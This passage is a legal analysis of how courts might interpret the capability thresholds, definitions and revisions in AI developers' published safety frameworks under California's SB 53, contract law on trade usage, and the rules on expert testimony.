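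The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks of five developers as they stood in late 2025. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds were mainly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or scores. xAI set a numerical threshold, requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the institute found that xAI had not tied this figure to any threat scenario or specific safeguard. A judge could therefore have trouble deciding what xAI had to do after a model crossed the threshold, even though the crossing itself could be identified exactly.

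When a definition doesn't settle what a term means, a judge can look at the rest of the document before turning to outside evidence. Differences in wording between neighbouring thresholds can help, as differences between patent claims helped the judges in *Phillips*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. To cross the second, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic presumably used different words because it meant different things, so a model can significantly help someone without replacing an expert. This limits how much help "significantly" can require, though it doesn't settle how little would be enough.

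### Definitions by example

OpenAI never defines when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them in an appendix, but says these are not "a definitive checklist" for any particular launch. A plaintiff therefore can't prove a breach just by showing that OpenAI left out a measure on the list. But the list gives the court some idea of the kind and strength of protection OpenAI had in mind.

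In *Phillips*, the full court refused to limit the word "baffles" to angled baffles, even though every baffle in the patent stood at an angle. Examples normally illustrate a term without limiting it. They are stronger evidence of what a term includes, because an author who gives something as an example of a term will struggle to argue later that the term excludes it.

That works only if the examples are consistent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into risk tiers and gives a description and examples for each. A model in Tier 1 for biological and similar weapons offers minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts. Yet the Tier 1 examples include a model that troubleshoots common failures without prompting and one that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The examples for Tier 2, the level that corresponds to High, include detailed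 information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A model that walks a user through a failed experiment could match the examples for both tiers. A court would then have to go back to the descriptions and decide, without help from the examples, whether the model gave meaningful help to novices.

Examples are more useful when they give a scale. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would otherwise require one of "a small number" of leading specialists, and a footnote adds "e.g., hundreds". The threshold therefore covers work that 300 people in the world could do, and almost certainly doesn't cover work that 30,000 could do. The parties could still disagree about a figure of 2,000, but the dispute would at least be about the number of people.

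### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's safety levels show how much the meaning of a defined term can change. The company has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In early December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

At first "ASL" referred both to models and to the safeguards they needed. Version 2.0, in October 2024, limited the term to groups of safeguards and called the triggers for them "Capability Thresholds". So in 2023 a statement that a model "is ASL-2" would have been partly about the model's abilities, but by 2025 it could only be about its safeguards. Anthropic still used the term in the older way in its note on the March 2025 changes, which refers to "ASL-N models".

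That note records the end of an early pledge by Anthropic to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The ASL-4 evaluations, for example, were due by the time it had ASL-3 models. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, explaining that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute noted that the safeguards for ASL-4 were still undefined under the version that followed. If a contract had promised ASL-4 safeguards at that point, a court would have had no standard to apply. A plaintiff could at most have tried to enforce the pledge to write the definitions, and only for the period before Anthropic withdrew it.

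Six weeks later, Anthropic changed a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under the control of a foreign government. From May 14, 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) than from theft. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision, but it removed the protection that would matter to a customer worried about a rogue engineer.

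Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026. It now uses ASLs only for protections it already has in place, because it found fixed lists of controls for future levels too rigid. In version 3.4 it undertakes to maintain or improve "our ASL-3 protections". It mentions some of them, including filters that screen user requests and model answers, and adds "a number of noteworthy security controls" without naming them. The document no longer contains the old standard, but a judge deciding what "our ASL-3 protections" covered in late 2026 would probably go back to the standard in version 2.2 of May 2025, because the phrase refers to protections the company already had. The whole of that standard would then apply, including its exclusion of insiders.

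### Which version applies to a past act

A court would ordinarily apply the version of a definition in force when the developer acted, because a company can't comply with text it hasn't written yet and shouldn't escape a duty by deleting the text afterwards. In *Phillips*, the court likewise gave a patent's terms the meaning they had at the filing date.

Anthropic followed the same rule when it reviewed its first year under the policy. In October 2024, it listed as a shortfall a round of evaluations it had finished three days after the policy's three-month interval ended, although the new policy it was announcing allowed six months.

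Which version of a definition applies depends on the claim. If an announcement is allegedly misleading, the court would look at the version that readers could consult that day. In a contract case, the parties may have specified the version. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard later in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, so no model ever had the wider protection against insiders under that standard. But a customer whose April agreement promised ASL-3 security for future models could argue that the April definition was part of the contract. Anthropic would have a good answer if the agreement referred to the policy "as updated from time to time".

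It is harder to say how a court would treat a clarification. The threshold for AI-driven research in version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic adopted the rate of progress and described the update as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. If a plaintiff claimed that the company had crossed the threshold in March because its researchers were twice as productive, a judge would have to start from the wording of version 3.0. The April note would be outside evidence of what that wording meant. It would deserve more weight than testimony because Anthropic did not write it with a lawsuit in mind, but in it Anthropic also admitted that the old text could be read two ways.

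Anthropic has since made the definition more exact. Under the arithmetic in version 3.4, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, total progress is ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold progress in a year, because two years of ninefold growth (9 × 9) happen in one. The threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

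That wording mattered in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated November 9 stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner concluded that both statements could be true, and the definition supports that view. An investor who sued over the apparent contradiction would have to address version 3.4, which was in force on both days.

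SB 53 affects which version a court would apply. The Act took effect in January 2026, so it does not apply to the changes of March and May 2025. A claim based on those changes would have to rest on a contract or on the law of misleading statements. The Act also gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a developer can adopt a change before publishing it. For example, a developer might loosen a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 10 that would have crossed the old threshold, and publish the change on June 28.

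The developer would argue that the 30 days run from a change it has already made, so the new text was in force on June 10. The attorney general would reply that the Act requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, and that on June 10 the public could see only the old one. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a company could release a model under rules that nobody outside the company had read. But the wording supports both readings, and no court has ruled on the question.

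Developers can avoid this problem by publishing each new version of their policy no later than the day it takes effect, as Anthropic promises to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Act's 30-day deadline, so a change could still take effect before it is published. Either way, the published reasons would be useful evidence if a company narrowed a definition shortly before a release that depended on the change.

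### Fifty deaths or thousands

OpenAI's two frameworks give different figures for the harm they cover. The *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not define "severe harm" separately, but its definition of "systemic risk" includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

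If "thousands" starts at 2,000, the two death figures differ by a factor of 40. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, the money figures differ by a factor of 200. But the governance document's definition is not always broader, because the two definitions also count different things.

| Hypothetical harm | *Preparedness Framework* definition | *Frontier Governance Framework* figures |
|---|---|---|
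| One attack that kills 300 people and causes $20 billion in damage | Not met | Met |
| One attack that kills 40 people and gravely injures 3,000, with little property damage | Met | Not met |
| 1,000 separate cyberattacks that cost $300 million each and kill nobody | Met | Not met |

The attack with 3,000 injuries would still be a systemic risk, because OpenAI also defines that term to include catastrophic risk under SB 53, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The cyberattacks would not meet the numerical thresholds unless a court treated them as one incident.

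The difference affects what the safeguards must achieve. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards make an attack on thousands of people very unlikely but leave a real chance of one that kills 300. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could say that it had sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. The other document requires OpenAI to keep systemic risk within "acceptable levels" or add measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", and an attack that kills 300 people counts toward that risk.

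OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its designated framework under SB 53, that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The lower figures in the *Frontier Governance Framework* should therefore govern in a suit over the Act's duty to comply. The *Preparedness Framework*'s higher figures should govern if a business customer's contract names that framework, or if OpenAI announces that it followed that framework in releasing a model.

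The two documents are still connected. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of its deployment governance. When it published the newer document on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The attorney general could therefore argue that the statutory framework includes the older document, so that a breach of either breaks the law. This argument should fail on the meaning of severe harm, because OpenAI expressly reserved the right to use different definitions. It is stronger on deployment governance, because readers need the older document for the details.

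SB 53 had also been in force for almost five months by May 28. For a model released in that period, a court would first have to establish which document OpenAI was then using as its framework under the Act. The obvious candidate is the *Preparedness Framework*, under which "severe harm" would keep its higher threshold. That might not help OpenAI much, because a company's definitions in its own framework can't change the meaning of "catastrophic risk" in the statute. The attorney general could argue that a framework aimed at harms with thousands of casualties failed to cover the smaller disasters that the Act requires a developer to address. OpenAI would point to its footnote, where it states that its safety measures also deal with many harms below that level.

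Anthropic similarly addresses SB 53's numerical definition of "catastrophic risk" in compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy gives the term its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the Act's threshold for deaths, but Anthropic could reasonably argue that it was not a catastrophe under the policy.

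## Trade usage: what a term means in the industry

OpenAI's definition of High capability depends on the word "meaningful", which OpenAI doesn't define. When a document doesn't explain such a word, each side in a lawsuit will tell the court what people in the industry mean by it. American contract law allows this, but whoever relies on an industry meaning has to prove that it exists.

### The test

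The rule for commercial contracts is section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations. California's version is section 1303 of the California Commercial Code (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* has almost the same wording. The section defines a usage of trade as a practice with "such regularity of observance" in a place, vocation or trade that people can justifiably expect the parties to a deal to follow it.

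The party relying on a trade usage must prove its existence and scope as facts, and must notify the other side in time to prevent unfair surprise. The usage then applies to people in the trade and anyone else who knows or should know of it. It can give a word a special meaning or qualify a term of the agreement. A court reads the usage and the written terms as consistent if it reasonably can; otherwise, the written terms prevail. The parties' own conduct, under this contract or earlier ones, also takes priority over trade usage.

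English courts once required a custom to be ancient and universal. The drafters' commentary, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, drops both requirements and recognises new usages, as well as those that "the great majority of decent dealers" observe even though a few others disagree. The AI industry's youth therefore does not in itself prevent a term from having a trade usage there.

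The Code's sales rules cover goods, and access to an AI model over the internet looks more like a service. A judge would therefore probably turn to general contract law, as summarised in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential but non-binding work by a private body of judges and lawyers. Under section 202, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, technical terms have their technical meaning "when used in a transaction within their technical field", unless the parties show a different intention. A court can apply this rule without first finding the words ambiguous.

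In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a restaurant tenant has agreed to pay for "fuel" used in cooking. If local restaurants use "fuel" to include electricity, the tenant may have to pay for electricity too. But suppose the lease also says that a tenant who installs a new electric range must fit a separate meter and pay for the power the range uses. That clause would have little purpose if "fuel" already covered electricity, so the parties evidently didn't adopt the local usage. A safety framework can likewise override an industry meaning without expressly rejecting it.

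Proving a trade meaning may also leave the case undecided. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case, a lease penalised a builder who failed to develop some land by a deadline. The builder showed that local property dealers call a lot "developed" once it has water and sewer lines and is ready for construction. The owner had understood the word to require buildings, or at least a start on them. The appeal court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant.

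### California's rules

Section 1644 of California's Civil Code gives the words of a contract their "ordinary and popular sense", unless the parties used them in a technical sense or usage has given them a special meaning. *Law Does Not Require Legalese* (2023), an essay on contract drafting, cites the section as evidence that courts prefer everyday language to lawyers' language. Under section 1645, courts read technical words as people in the relevant profession or business usually understand them, unless the parties clearly used them in a different sense. California's standard civil jury instructions (CACI) cite section 1645 as the authority for their instruction on technical words.

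Under Section 1861 of the Code of Civil Procedure, courts presume that the terms of a writing have their general meaning, but a party can offer evidence that a term has a local or technical meaning and that the parties used it that way in that writing.

The California Supreme Court went further in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968). A contractor replacing the cover of a steam turbine had promised to indemnify the power company for damage to property. The cover fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had meant the promise to cover only other people's property, but the trial judge thought the wording was plain and refused to consider the evidence. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge must provisionally consider credible evidence of what the parties meant, and admit it if the words are "reasonably susceptible" to that meaning.

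Many other courts are stricter. A teaching note in Open Casebook describes the older approach, still followed notably in New York, under which a judge who sees no ambiguity on the face of a document won't consider outside evidence. Courts using either approach would consider such evidence in a dispute over "meaningful". The California rule matters more for a phrase such as "before deployment", which looks clear to a layperson but may have a narrower meaning to specialists.

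These rules are for contracts. Section 1861 first refers to "a writing", which would include a safety framework, but ends with how to construe "the agreement", and a framework published under SB 53 isn't an agreement. A court enforcing the Act would have to borrow these rules, much as the Ninth Circuit borrowed contract rules for the Los Angeles stormwater permit. Borrowing section 1645 seems reasonable, since a company that publishes technical words can expect technical readers to give them their usual meaning.

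### Chicken

The best-known American case on trade meaning is *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960). A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York seller. The larger birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, were old and fit only for stewing. The buyer sued, arguing that in the poultry trade "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying.

Judge Henry Friendly found the word ambiguous, since dictionaries supported both sides. The seller was new to the poultry business when it made the contracts in 1957, so the buyer had to show either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so well known that anyone in the seller's position must have known of it. The buyer did not prove actual knowledge, and New York law set a very high standard for inferring it.

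The buyer's witnesses also undercut their own testimony. One, who bought poultry for a chain of Swiss cooperatives, testified that he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own contracts he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. Another worked for a company that had supplied the disputed birds. He said that stewing birds weren't chickens, but when the seller had asked his company for "chickens", he had asked which kind it wanted. Market reports supported the buyer by distinguishing chicken from "fowl". For the seller, a processor testified that everything except a goose, a duck or a turkey was a chicken, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The contract called for government-inspected Grade A birds, so those regulations could be used to define its terms.

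The price also supported the seller's broader reading. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and it could hardly have expected the seller to take a loss. Friendly dismissed the claim because the buyer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning and had failed to meet it, so he didn't need to hold that "chicken" always includes old hens.

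Anyone trying to prove a trade meaning in AI could face the same problem as the Swiss cooperatives' buyer. An expert might testify that "novice" has an accepted meaning among people who test models for biological risk. Opposing counsel would ask why OpenAI needed to define the word, and why the expert's own papers define it too, if they do, because people seldom define a term that all their readers already understand the same way.

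### Fifty percent protein

Trade usage can change what a number in a contract means. In March 1930 W.J. Lake & Company agreed to buy 350 tons of horse meat scraps from Roscoe Hurst at $50 a ton. The contract specified "minimum 50% protein", with a discount of $5 a ton for anything that tested lower. About 140 tons tested between 49.53 and 49.96 percent. Lake took the discount, and Hurst sued for the difference, about $700.

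Hurst argued that traders in meat scraps treated 49.5 percent as 50. The Oregon Supreme Court first heard the case in 1932, before any trial, on a motion that required the judges to assume that this usage existed and that Lake knew of it. They held that Hurst was entitled to prove the usage even though the contract seemed unambiguous. They mentioned that a number had also changed its meaning in bricklaying, where pay for "a thousand" bricks depended on the size of the wall rather than a count of the bricks.

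Hurst still had to prove the trade usage, as the second appeal, *Hurst v. W.J. Lake*, shows. A chemical engineer testified that no analysis could measure the protein content of organic matter more closely than six-tenths of a percentage point. A man who had worked for the Swift packing company for 25 years, another trader and Hurst himself confirmed the half-point tolerance. Lake's witnesses denied it, but Lake had conceded in a letter to Hurst that the trade classed 49.5 percent as 50, while arguing that the word "minimum" in this contract excluded the practice. The court upheld judgment for Hurst because competent evidence supported his case.

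The tolerance in the meat trade was close to the error of the test, and an AI developer could make a similar argument about a benchmark. xAI's limit, for example, is one restricted question answered in 20, or 5 percent. If the test had 500 independent questions, the standard error of a 5 percent score would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about one percentage point. A measured score of 5.8 percent would then be statistically consistent with a true rate of 5. The developer would have a good scientific argument that the score doesn't prove the true rate is above the limit. But to argue that "5 percent" *means* anything up to 5.8, it would need people from other companies to testify, as they did for Hurst, that everyone in the business reads such limits that way.

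### The posted price of asphalt

Nanakuli, a paving contractor on Oahu, bought its asphalt from Shell under a long-term contract signed in 1969. The contract set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton and applied the increase to 7,200 tons that Nanakuli needed for work it had already priced. Nanakuli argued that suppliers on Oahu always gave "price protection", charging the old price for work a paver had already committed to. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Ninth Circuit restored it in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981).

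Much of the appeal concerned which businesses counted as part of the trade. Shell wanted to count only asphalt sellers, and the island had just one besides Shell. Judge Hoffman, who wrote the opinion, also allowed evidence from suppliers of crushed rock, the other main ingredient of paving, because Shell worked closely with the paving business and should have known its practices. Government agencies refused to let pavers pass on price increases, so every supplier had good reason to hold prices on existing bids. Shell couldn't identify any supplier that had refused to do so before 1974, and Shell itself had protected Nanakuli in this way at both earlier increases under the contract.

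Shell's other main argument was that the written price term excluded the practice. Hoffman replied that a usage may qualify a written term as long as it doesn't "totally negate" it. Price protection applied only when prices rose and only to work already committed, so the jury could treat it as an exception to the written price.

An AI developer might use this reasoning to narrow a promise. Suppose a cloud contract requires the developer to apply all its biological safeguards before giving anyone outside the company access to a High model. The developer gives outside testers a version without them and argues that all developers do this, because testers can't measure a capability that the safeguards block. That usage would create an exception to the promise but leave the rest intact, and if the practice is as common as the developer says, the argument should succeed against a customer that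 knows the industry. It is weaker against the attorney general, who has no contract with the developer. A court might also doubt that an unwritten industry practice can create an exception to a text that SB 53 requires developers to publish clearly.

Hoffman stressed how unusual the facts were, including the tiny market and the close partnership between the two companies. Frontier AI is also a small market, which makes its members' practices easier to prove. But Oahu's suppliers had answered the same question the same way through repeated price increases, whereas AI developers have seldom had to decide publicly whether a model crossed a given threshold.

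### A trade with a written dictionary

Dealers in credit derivatives, unlike poultry sellers, have published definitions of their terms. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller must compensate the buyer if a listed "credit event" occurs. The parties' contracts incorporate standard definitions of those events published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the dealers' trade body.

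In October 2001 a fund called Eternity Global bought credit default swaps on Argentine government bonds from Morgan Guaranty. The next month Argentina invited bondholders to voluntarily exchange their bonds for loans, which were secured but had mostly less favourable terms. The fund argued that the offer was a "restructuring", one of the credit events listed in the contracts, but Morgan refused to pay. A trial judge dismissed the fund's claim based on the wording of the contracts.

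The federal appeals court in New York revived the contract claim in *Eternity Global v. Morgan Guaranty* (2004). It read the definitions as an intelligent person familiar with the customs and terminology of the trade would, but found that they didn't clearly settle whether a voluntary exchange counted. The parties would need evidence about usage in the credit derivatives market, even though specialists had written the definition for exactly this kind of contract. New York courts are considered strict in interpreting contracts, but even there a judge may need to know the trade to decide whether a term is ambiguous.

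### How parties prove a usage in practice

Legal textbooks generally assume that a party needs an expert to prove a trade usage. To check what parties had actually done, Lisa Bernstein collected 173 disputes over sales of goods for *Custom in the Courts* (2015), all decided between 1970 and 2007, in which someone had raised a trade usage. She could establish what evidence the parties had used in 103 of them, from case files or from the opinion.

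Most of that evidence came from the parties themselves. In about 63 percent of the cases that went to trial, the only evidence of the usage was testimony from a party or its employees. A witness from outside the two companies testified in only 31.5 percent of the trials in which the court found that a usage existed. Parties offered trade codes or similar publications in 11 percent of the 103 cases, and courts admitted them in 6 percent. In the disputes over interpreting a contract or filling a gap in one, nobody produced statistics on how often the trade followed the practice.

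One of her examples is a dispute over used farm machinery. A witness with forty years' experience was asked whether sellers customarily gave warranties on used combines. He answered "no" and said nothing else about the scope of the usage. The court found that the usage existed.

Outside evidence didn't noticeably improve a party's chances. Courts found a usage in 85 percent of the trials with only party testimony, compared with 73 percent of those with outside witnesses or trade codes, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A party with a weak case could also avoid early dismissal by arguing usage. In five out of six cases where this argument defeated a motion for judgment without a trial, the only support was an affidavit from the party's own employee.

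Bernstein concludes that courts should rely less on trade usage when interpreting contracts between businesses, but her figures come from reported cases, which she acknowledges may be unrepresentative. When two sides seriously contest a usage, the result depends on findings of fact that an appeal is unlikely to overturn, so those disputes may produce few published opinions. More than a third of her 103 cases involved agriculture. Some industries with written codes send their disputes to private arbitration.

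Still, the pattern suggests that a party could easily raise a claim about what AI specialists mean by a term. A developer's head of safety could swear that everyone in the field takes "meaningful" help to require success in a laboratory trial, and that might be enough to get the question to a jury. The developer would probably meet more resistance there than the man with the combines did, because the attorney general or a large customer could easily find specialists who disagree. The limits on expert testimony would then matter.

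### Help to a novice, in six frameworks

Almost every developer worries about a model that helps an unskilled person make a biological weapon, so the threshold for that risk is a good place to look for a shared meaning. The comparison below uses the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and the frameworks that Amazon and Meta published in February 2025.

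| Framework | Who receives the help | How much help it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training | Enough to "significantly help" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
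| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets the person reliably make and use a weapon |
| Meta, February 2025 | Actors with low or moderate skill | "Significant uplift" toward carrying out an attack |
| xAI, late 2025 | Not specified | Answers to one in 20 restricted questions |

Five of the six concern people who couldn't easily build a weapon unaided, and how much a model adds to what those people could do otherwise. Specialists call this added ability "uplift", and of all the terms in the vocabulary, it is the most likely to have an established trade meaning. If a plaintiff argued that a model gave uplift simply because it repeated facts from a public textbook, the developer could probably show that nobody in the field uses the word that way.

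The frameworks agree less on the details that would decide a case. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the person's training, whereas Google DeepMind describes the person's resources. A well-funded group with no scientists and a poor graduate student in microbiology would therefore each fall on different sides of the line under different frameworks. Amazon's threshold is met only if the person becomes able to make and use a weapon reliably, while Meta's is met if the model brings an attack significantly closer.

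The frameworks also measure the added help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's older threshold uses the resources available in 2023, and Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, presumably those available at the time of the assessment. Suppose 5 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with those of 2023 and 30 percent with what anyone can use today, and a new model raises the figure to 33 percent. That is an increase of 28 percentage points against the first baseline, 23 against the second and 3 against the third. The same test result could therefore count as a large uplift under OpenAI's wording and almost none under Amazon's.

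No two of the six use exactly the same words to describe the amount of help. "Significant", "meaningful" and "material" might be synonyms, or they might reflect different tolerances for risk. The table doesn't show which, because none of these companies defines its adjective with a number.

### Whether the agreement is regular enough

METR's survey of common elements is limited evidence of trade usage because the similarities it found are mostly structural. A court could use the survey to establish that developers ordinarily tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but would learn little from it about how much help counts as significant.

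*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) provides evidence against a common standard. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent, while a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. If the companies all did the same things, combining their practices would not raise the score, so the gap between 35 and 52 shows that their good practices differ. The paper also found that almost no company set numerical limits on the risk it would tolerate. This shared omission is a usage of a kind, but it does not help a judge interpret "significantly".

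Developers' conduct might eventually establish a shared meaning that their documents don't. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each applied stronger biological safeguards to a new model as a precaution, without concluding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. If other developers regularly did the same, a plaintiff could argue that the industry treats a threshold as met once a company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it. Two companies acting within a few months of each other are not enough to establish that usage. Their use of the word "precaution" also suggests they thought the threshold itself might still be higher.

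A developer's past decisions could also matter because, under the Restatement's commentary, one side's conduct can be evidence against that side, though "self-serving conduct is not entitled to weight". If a company had treated one model as High because of a certain result, it would have trouble explaining why a later model with the same result was not High. A history of deciding that its models fell short of High would help it less.

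On the present evidence, a party should be able to prove that "uplift" means an increase over what people could do without the model, and that the threshold is about people well short of expert level. It would probably fail to prove a shared meaning for "significant" or "meaningful". A party whose case depends on such a meaning would lose that argument, as the Swiss buyer did. That party could be the attorney general, arguing that a ten-point gain is significant in the trade, or a developer, arguing that the trade requires a doubling. The judge would then rely on the word's ordinary meaning and whatever the rest of the framework adds.

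An industry meaning also binds some people more readily than others. A frontier developer is a member of the trade, so the state or a customer could hold it to an established usage without proving that the developer knew of it. An ordinary subscriber isn't a member and usually has no reason to know how specialists talk. A bank that regularly buys customised models is somewhere in between. In *Nanakuli*, Hoffman quoted two commentators who thought that people who regularly deal with a trade should know its usages, as farmers should know something about selling seed.

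### Whether an industry paper is a trade code

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes papers on safety frameworks, thresholds and tests for biological risk. If one of these papers counted as a "trade code or similar record" under section 1303, a judge rather than a jury would interpret it, as a question of law.

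But the section applies only "if it is established" that the record embodies a usage, so somebody must first prove that developers regularly follow what the paper describes. A paper that recommends a practice, or sets out several options, doesn't prove that anyone has adopted it. For example, it would be hard to persuade a judge that the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* records settled custom, since its title describes the taxonomy as preliminary. The derivatives definitions are different because dealers write them into their contracts every day.

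A Forum paper would still be useful as ordinary evidence. It is more reliable than testimony from one company's employee because it wasn't written for a lawsuit and several competing companies endorse it. It would carry the most weight against a member that helped write it, and less against xAI if xAI had no part in it.

The parties to a contract can avoid the problem by naming the paper as the source of their definitions. The paper then applies because they agreed to it, even if no one else in the industry follows it, much as the reference to government grades brought the Department of Agriculture's classes of chicken into the Swiss buyer's contract. Naming the paper would protect a hospital or bank with enough bargaining power to ask for it. The attorney general can't negotiate the wording of a framework and would benefit only if the developer cited the paper in it.

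## Expert witnesses, and proof that a model crossed a threshold

In a lawsuit over a safety framework, an expert witness can explain what practitioners mean by a term such as "reasonably hardened targets", or testify about whether a particular model could break into such targets. A security consultant who has never tested an AI model might explain the term well, while an engineer who has spent a year running the tests may have no useful opinion on how the rest of the industry uses it. Courts hear both kinds of testimony but watch testimony about meaning more closely, because a witness explaining a term can easily end up saying what the document requires, which is for the judge to decide.

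### Getting an expert admitted

In federal court, expert testimony must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Trial Magazine (2025) reprints. The side offering the witness must show it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The rule has stated that burden explicitly only since December 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. Before then, some judges left weaknesses in an expert's data for the jury to evaluate.

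California's attorney general would probably sue under SB 53 in a state court, which has its own rules on expert testimony. The leading decision is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a dental implant company with about half of one percent of the world market, accused the university of spoiling a clinical trial of its implant. Its expert estimated the lost profits by comparing Sargon with the industry's multinational leaders. The trial judge excluded this testimony, and the California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. A California judge must exclude an opinion if it is speculative, if it relies on material that an expert could not reasonably use, or if the material does not support the expert's reasoning. But the judge may not pick the better of two competing experts, since the court "does not resolve scientific controversies".

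An AI expert could fail this test by claiming too much for a benchmark. Suppose a witness testifies that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, based only on the model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam. Even if the exam is sound, the judge could find too large a gap between the score and the conclusion. If two experts have run proper trials with novices and still disagree, both should be allowed to testify.

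A footnote in *Sargon* leaves in place California's rule that evidence from a new scientific technique must rest on methods that the relevant scientific community generally accepts, a test that the federal courts have abandoned. The rule could also make AI test results harder to admit. No court has decided whether an AI capability evaluation is a "technique" in this sense or just part of the basis for an ordinary expert opinion. A developer could argue that a six-month-old benchmark is not yet generally accepted, but that argument would be harder to make if the developer had relied on the same benchmark when it decided to release the model.

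These rules exist mainly to protect juries, so they matter less when a judge decides the facts. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant has no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A court might well hold the same for SB 53. If so, most objections to an expert would affect how much weight the judge gives the testimony rather than whether the judge hears it.

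Some evaluations use one AI model to grade another's answers. If a party offered those grades without a human expert to defend them, a federal judge would have no special rule to apply. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces a draft rule that would have held such evidence to the standards of Rule 702. The advisory committee declined to move it forward in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of it was more than three years away.

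### What an expert may not say about a document

*Marx & Co. v. Diners' Club* (1977), from the federal appeals court in New York, is the usual authority for the limit on an expert's first job. The owners of a travel agency had sold it to Diners' Club for shares they could not freely sell until the company registered them with the SEC. Diners' Club had promised to use its "best efforts" to make the registration effective, but the registration never became effective. On the last day of a three-week trial, the sellers called a securities lawyer, Stanley Friedman, who told the jury that the phrase imposed "an absolute, unconditional responsibility" to start work promptly. He also rejected the company's excuses one by one. The jury awarded $533,000.

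Judge Gurfein and his colleagues ordered a new trial. Friedman knew how companies register shares, so he could have described the usual steps and how long each takes, and the jury could have compared them with what Diners' Club did. But he could not properly tell the jury what the contract required the company to do or whether its excuses were legally valid. Gurfein worried that allowing such testimony would turn trials into "battles of paid advocates posing as experts".

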